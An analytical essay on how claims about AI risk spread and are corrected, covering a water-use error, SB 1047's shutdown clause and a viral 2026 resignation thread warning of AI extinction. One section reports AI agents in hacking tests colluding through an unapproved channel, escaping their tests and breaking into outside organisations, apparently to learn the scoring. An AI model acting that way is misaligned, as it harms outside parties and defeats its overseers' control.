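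The water case gives this mechanism some support. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* presents Hao's error as perhaps the best-known debunked case and concludes that wasting water is not among the AI industry's faults. But experts who spoke to WIRED, in a story republished by Undark (2025), distinguished between places. Fengqi You of Cornell University said that water use was not a nationwide crisis but would be a big problem where water was already scarce. Hao's error about Cerrillos doesn't affect that claim. Masley also has other reasons for his view, such as the much larger amounts of water used for burgers and golf courses, and those may have persuaded his readers. The drone case is evidence against the mechanism, since Stratton and Kehrt kept the argument after the story was discredited.

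An exaggerated claim also makes a later, moderate one look like a concession. If Hao had written from the start that a single building could use more water than the homes of 88,000 people, in a country with a long drought, readers would probably have found it striking. After "one thousand times", the true figure seems weak by comparison, although Undark called it "still nothing to sneeze at".

Similarly, in the debate over SB 1047, it was fair to ask whether executives should swear to predictions, but by August 2024 anyone who asked seemed to be defending what was left of the claim about jail. Wiener answered Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator under the same heading, even though Andreessen Horowitz hadn't made the cruder claim in the passage he quoted. Legislators still removed the perjury penalty, so looking like a retreat didn't make the moderate objection fail.

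Loose terms can also lead each side to refute a claim that the other didn't make. SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, which people called a "kill switch". The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li objected that this would destroy open-source AI, since nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener answered that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession. Brookings found the bill ambiguous, because one clause limited the requirement to copies "controlled by a developer" while another applied it to any "covered model". The legislature resolved the ambiguity by adding the same limit to the second clause.

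### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The auditor METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency.

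These incidents resemble both of the earlier false stories. The newspapers of 2017 described programs that talked among themselves while their makers lost control, and Hamilton imagined a machine that attacked whatever stood between it and a higher score. The events of 2026 don't make either report true, since Facebook's engineers didn't panic and the drone killed nobody. But someone who argues that AI agents may get round the limits people set for them can now cite an investigation instead of a thought experiment.

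The investigation shows that agents can break out of a test and cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend, which supports part of the argument about loss of control. It doesn't show that they would resist a serious attempt to stop them, or that more capable systems would endanger humanity. O'Shaughnessy wrote in 2023 that leaders shouldn't let talk of superintelligence harm other AI policy unless evidence emerged that it was "more than just science fiction". He could consistently hold that view today, because the break-ins are not evidence of superintelligence, but they do contradict the broader claim that any escape from human control is science fiction.

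People who remembered the drone had good reason to wait for confirmation of the first reports. In this case, OpenAI itself traced the attack to its own agents, and companies seldom admit something so damaging unless it is true. Listeners who think frightening stories help sell AI will find the admission less convincing. They may also object that OpenAI restricted what METR could examine, so outsiders still have to take some of the account on trust.

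### Whether corrections work

Baum warned in 2018 that telling people "X is false" could strengthen their belief in X, which psychologists call the *backfire effect*. Later research suggests this is rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter corrected false political claims on 52 topics in experiments with more than 10,000 people and found no topic on which the correction backfired. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), the same researchers found that fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain made people's beliefs more accurate, and that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

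Correcting a fact doesn't necessarily change the opinion that goes with it. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues found that corrections gave Donald Trump's supporters more accurate beliefs about his claims but hardly affected how they felt about him. A reader may accept that a data centre would have used 1.045 times as much water as the residents, not 1,045 times, and still dislike data centres as much as before. This can be rational, because she may have had other reasons for disliking them. Undark suggests that much of the anger about water is really about whether AI's benefits justify its downsides.

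Experiments also ensure that people see the correction, which the internet doesn't. Very few people who shared the Facebook story in 2021 are likely to have read The Register in 2017. Corrections probably work best when they appear in the same place as the original claim. Hao changed the book itself, and her explanation resembles the detailed refutations that Baum recommends. It gives the cause of the error, the old and new figures, and a calculation that readers can repeat.

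None of these studies tested claims about AI risk, but an experiment could do so with the drone story. One group would read the story, a second would read the story and the correction, and a third would read neither. All three would then say whether the event happened, how likely they think AI systems are to resist human control, and how much they trust people who warn about it. If the second group was less worried or less trusting than the third, the false story would have done lasting damage to the sound argument, even among people who knew the story was false.

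## The resignation post of September 2026 as a case of rapid spread

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a British mathematician, had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on *pretraining*, the stage at which an AI model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he posted from a park bench in San Francisco, a week after moving from pretraining to safety research. His thread had more than 150 million views within two days. Many people recorded what they saw and when, so the case shows unusually clearly how a warning spreads and what gets lost as it does.

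### What Coxon wrote

NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces most of the thread. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people admitted this more frankly in private than to the press. He said coming systems would be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to win the race themselves. He urged researchers to demand different conditions, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

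Most of this is testimony, but colleagues could confirm or deny the claim about what developers believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it the same evening. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He said that present models posed little risk, and that he feared systems that become superintelligent by improving themselves. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior staff were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both men work on safety, so their replies are better evidence about Anthropic's safety researchers than about AI developers in general.

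The thread explains little about how AI would kill everyone. Coxon added one step to the argument in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, which To Vima republished. He feared that systems able to improve themselves could become advanced enough to refuse commands. But he did not explain in the interview why they would refuse, or why refusing would lead to human extinction. The paper by Chan and colleagues, published three weeks later, covers more of the steps.

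### Hour by hour

Coxon told CNN that he had written the thread in advance and revised it several times with a friend, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*. He wanted it to go "a bit viral" and asked about ten people to share it. He had also given the *Journal* its interview.

Sources disagree about whether the interview or the thread appeared first. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, says the *Journal*'s article appeared just before 8 p.m. Eastern time and the thread followed within 20 minutes. L'ADN, a French magazine, says the article appeared a few hours after the thread.

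*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) links to three of the posts on X, where each post's ID number includes the time it was posted. The ID of Coxon's first post gives 8:04 p.m., which fits The Daily Wire's account well. The table combines the times of all three posts with the other reports.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September, just before 8 p.m. | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes its interview |
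| 8:04 p.m. | Coxon posts his thread |
| About 8:15 p.m. | Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, shares it with 50,000 followers |
| By about 8:20 p.m. | Staff of Encode AI and the AI Policy Network, which campaign for AI regulation, have shared it |
| 9:27 p.m. | Hubinger endorses it |
| 9 September, 11:14 a.m. | Senator Bernie Sanders posts about it |

The thread appeared after midnight in Europe, so some European reports date it 9 September. An early report by Fortune (2026) gave the day as Monday, but it was Tuesday.

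### How many views, and how many people

Reports of the post's first-day views range from more than 70 million to over 115 million. PBS News Hour said on 9 September that the post had more than 70 million views. Kleine Zeitung reported more than 90 million in the first 24 hours. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a newsletter last edited at 3:45 that afternoon, gives 104 million. Later the same day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million.

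These figures conflict less than they seem to. "More than 70 million" was still true when the count reached 104 million, and the broadcast probably used a number from earlier in the day. The first-day total was therefore above 100 million and may have been near 115 million.

Views then grew more slowly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported over 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September. The highest figure is 171 million, in Kleine Zeitung, so nearly nine-tenths of those views came in the first 44 hours.

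Kleine Zeitung also says that 171 million people read the message, but nobody knows how many did. X counts a view whenever the post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views without reading it. If each person who saw the post saw it three times on average, 171 million views would mean 57 million people. That would still be an enormous audience for a thread about AI safety, but it wouldn't show how many of them took in what the thread said.

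### Four months or three years

Reports of how long Coxon worked at Anthropic vary even more widely. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have *vested* (become his to keep). Kleine Zeitung, citing *The Washington Post*, says he joined in May, which is consistent with his account. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) mentions reports of as little as six weeks. NDTV reported a "three-year stint" at Anthropic, apparently because Coxon had written that he spent three years across both companies.

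Four months is almost certainly right, and the difference affects what he could testify to. Someone who arrived in May could describe what colleagues were saying that summer but would have seen little of how Anthropic behaved over time. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would do so under pressure.

### What the headlines kept

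All the headlines that repeated the extinction claim kept the word "could", but not all of them made clear that the claim was about what people believed. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes Coxon as saying that "AI could kill us all by end of decade", when he had written that other people believed this. Hubinger and Marks could confirm a claim about what people believed, but not one about what AI will do. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* kept the distinction with the word "fear".

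Axios combined two forecasts when it reported three researchers' warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon's date was the end of the decade, about four years away, but Hubinger's 10% covered the next ten years.

Headline writers also changed people's rank and tone. Coxon was a "worker" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), an "engineer" in Fortune's first report and an "insider" at Axios. Hopkins's headline called Hubinger, who leads one area of research, "safety chief". Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) called the thread an "alarming rant", and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* called him a "Doomlord". A reader who saw only "rant" or "Doomlord" was given an opinion of Coxon before hearing what he had claimed.

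The headlines were worst at conveying the reasons for the fear. The Inquirer's at least suggests that companies are reckless. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) quotes only "Crunch Time for Humanity" in its headline. None of these headlines mentions self-improvement, though Coxon and Hubinger both based their fear on it. They also omit Coxon's point, which he made plainly on CNN, that today's models are not the danger. International Business Times quoted him on this, but only readers who opened the article would have seen it.

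### The suspicion of staging

Elon Musk, who owns X, said he did not believe that a post from a new and almost inactive account had ever spread like this. Coxon replied, "I'm real and these are my real beliefs", according to a blog post by Althouse (2026) that quotes *The Washington Post*.

L'ADN summarises a longer case that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made on the podcast *All-In* on 12 September. He said an acquaintance had seen the *Journal*'s article 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Kokotajlo had been a guest on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, on the same day. Staff of campaign groups were among the first to share the thread, and an Anthropic researcher endorsed it within two hours. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

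The Daily Wire quoted a researcher, Parker Thayer, who found that the organisations behind the first three people to share the thread with comments had all received grants on the advice of one fund, and asked what the odds of this were. The donor was Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. The grants included over $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project and $516,000 for Encode AI.

Tallinn is one of the biggest donors in a small field, and groups in that field comment on news like this as part of their work. If Coxon asked ten people in the field to share his thread, some of them would probably have received money from Tallinn, whether or not Tallinn knew anything about it. L'ADN lists Tallinn among the first sharers, but Thayer's account names Kokotajlo instead, so the magazine may have confused the donor with the recipient.

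Goertzel, who develops AI and thinks the fear of extinction is misguided, looked at Coxon's earlier history. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruism, though Goertzel calls the exact sum "online gossip". Coxon's beliefs therefore probably came before his work in AI companies, which makes it less likely that something he saw there converted him. But Goertzel also thinks those beliefs are heartfelt and calls Coxon "the real thing technically", whereas the Daily Wire had said he lacked an impressive technical background.

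### "Not at all"

The most damaging report came from Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley. According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. The firm has worked for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, so its clients come from both the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Neither the firm nor Coxon immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

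On 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. Coxon answered, "Not at all." He later made a narrower statement to *The Washington Post*, which reported that he "didn't work with any organizations to promote his announcement before posting it". Althouse pointed out how much this later statement depends on the words "work", "organizations" and "before".

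The narrower statement may well be true, since he could have asked ten individuals for help and brought in a firm, paid or unpaid, only after the thread took off. His answer on Fox is harder to defend. If Pirate Wires is right, a firm was booking interviews for him on the day he gave that answer. He may have thought Baier was asking only about the resignation itself, but most viewers would have taken him to mean that he had no help.

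It is well established that Coxon arranged a newspaper interview and asked acquaintances to share his thread. The evidence that DEY. helped with interviews is fairly good, but it rests on two unnamed people and an email. The evidence that Anthropic or Tallinn planned any of this consists of shared funding and good timing. L'ADN notes that a company about to sell shares has to be extremely careful about public statements, which makes a secret campaign about extinction a strange risk for Anthropic to take.

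Lambert thinks Coxon acted in good faith but calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination". He suspects Coxon shared his plans in group chats with safety campaigners, possibly including some politicians, and links to Sanders's post. But Sanders posted 15 hours after Coxon, when the story was already national news, so Sanders needed no advance notice.

Coordination is poor evidence of insincerity, because sincere people also want publicity. If 60% of sincere whistleblowers and 80% of insincere ones arrange press coverage in advance, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Coxon was insincere should raise it to 25% after learning about the interview. A misleading denial matters more, because it gives listeners a reason to trust Coxon less about things only he can report, such as what executives told him in private. It has no bearing on what Hubinger and Marks said in their own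 names, or on whether AI could cause extinction. Asianet Newsable notes that the Pirate Wires report did not challenge Coxon's claims about risk.

### Why this warning and not an earlier one

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. A good explanation of how widely Coxon's post spread has to fit all three cases.

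*Prepared networks* can explain the first few minutes, when the thread moved quickly from a nearly unknown account to people with large followings, but something else has to sustain the spread. Even if all ten people Coxon asked had as many followers as Kokotajlo, and every follower saw the thread once, that would make only 500,000 views, or 0.3% of the total. Leike and Sharma also had well-connected colleagues.

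A *costly signal* is a sacrifice that someone insincere would be unwilling to make. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and NDTV argued that this made him harder to dismiss. But the *Journal*'s article didn't mention the shares, and when Axios reported the sacrifice the next day, the thread already had about two-thirds of its eventual views. The sacrifice may have helped Coxon's credibility afterwards, but it can't explain most of his reach. The signal was also incomplete, because he kept his OpenAI shares.

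*Earlier incidents* had prepared the audience. An Associated Press report carried by PBS linked the resignation to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Lichtenberg also points to anger over data centres, which became a majority view only in February and March 2026, too late to help Leike's post spread and barely in time for Sharma's. This explanation fits all three posts. However, in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Coxon, signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. The letter followed the first of the break-ins but had far less effect, so a worried audience was apparently not enough on its own.

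*Platform ranking* probably played a part, because X decides which posts its users see. X's head of product once said that a *New York Times* post had ranked low because few users could get past the paywall, according to Protos' *Nate Silver says X is rigged*. Anyone on X could read Coxon's thread in full, which may have given it an advantage over the *Journal*'s article. But Leike and Sharma also posted their words directly on X, so the lack of a paywall can't explain why Coxon's thread spread further than their posts. X has the records that would show which accounts and recommendations produced the views.

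*Simple wording* fits better as an explanation for the post's spread. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" was a criticism of a company. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called his warning cryptic. Coxon told readers in one sentence who might die, how soon, and that the people responsible thought so too. Many people who shared the thread would have needed only that sentence.

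The replies from inside Anthropic also mattered. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* argues that the colleagues who agreed with Coxon were a bigger problem for the company than Coxon himself. One departing employee is easy to dismiss as disgruntled, but Hubinger gave a number while still working there.

The most likely explanation is that campaigners gave the thread a quick start, and a plain sentence then reached an audience that was already worried. Luck may have mattered as much as any of these factors. Lichtenberg cites the work of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on *availability cascades*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Small accidents of timing can start a cascade, and true warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was more right than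 Sharma.

### Replies to the argument

Many critics objected that Coxon had offered no argument or evidence. Forlini wrote that Coxon had given no screenshots, specific examples or plan. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. The complaint about evidence is fair, but the one about the plan is partly wrong. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, though he didn't say who should impose it or how.

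Two of the responses to the warning did not address whether it was correct. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Lambert did address it. By his account, insiders who expect rapid self-improvement argue that AI tools are already superhuman in some areas, such as mathematics, so by working on themselves they will become superhuman in every area that matters. He rejects that inference because he thinks AI models, though very good at mathematics and software, have severe limits in intuition and creativity. He adds that people still have to decide how a company uses its staff and computing power, which slows everything down. He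 expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up research but each gain is smaller than enthusiasts predict. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological disasters are worth debating.

Newport went further, writing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough, and that futurists have invoked self-improving machines since the 1960s to avoid technical detail. A reader replied that AI models had gone from below 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it within the year. This was slightly exaggerated, since the organisation that runs the test gave OpenAI's newest model 62.7% under standard conditions, and 99.9% only with added features that OpenAI had designed. Even the lower score is a reason to doubt confident claims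 about what these models will never do, but neither score shows that they can make themselves superintelligent.

Newport still wants someone to intervene. He compares the experiment that led to the Hugging Face attack to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will finish the course. He thinks belief in superintelligence makes the companies reckless, whether or not it is possible. He and Coxon disagree about extinction, but both think the companies should not carry on as they are.

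Both Lambert and Newport argue mainly about self-improvement, the step the headlines left out. Readers who had seen only the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 would have had trouble seeing what Lambert and Newport disagreed with.

### What politicians and companies did next

Politicians responded within hours. The Daily Wire cites a count of 2 governors, 7 senators and 13 members of the House of Representatives who answered the post with calls to regulate AI. Nineteen of the 22 were Democrats, though Lichtenberg calls the response bipartisan, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, did say the risk was "scary as hell".

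Several of them used the post to promote something they already wanted. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois mentioned an AI safety law he had already signed. Representative Pramila Jayapal went further than Coxon and called for companies to remove the executives responsible. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause and, according to The Daily Wire, for redistributing AI companies' profits. This doesn't show that Coxon changed their minds, but he gave them an occasion to speak and a large audience.

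The most important response from a company came on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI might progress faster than companies could understand or control it, and offered independent evaluators continuous access to Anthropic. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Sam Altman in supporting him. Musk did too, although he had found the spread of Coxon's post suspicious.

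Amodei published four days after Coxon's thread, and L'ADN raised the possibility that he was trying to regain control of the story. The thread probably affected the timing more than the content, since Amodei had already urged the industry to slow down and had signed the July letter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also called for a coordinated slowdown two days before the thread. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown, and President Trump rejected the warnings because he wanted to stay ahead of China.

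By 17 September the Free Press Journal had also reported that two Google DeepMind researchers had quit with a similar warning. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander continued their argument about extinction into November, but they had been arguing about AI for years. It is unknown whether the wider public was still paying attention by then. Weekly counts of news stories and internet searches would show how quickly interest faded, and a survey in November could show whether people knew what Coxon had said AI might do, and why.
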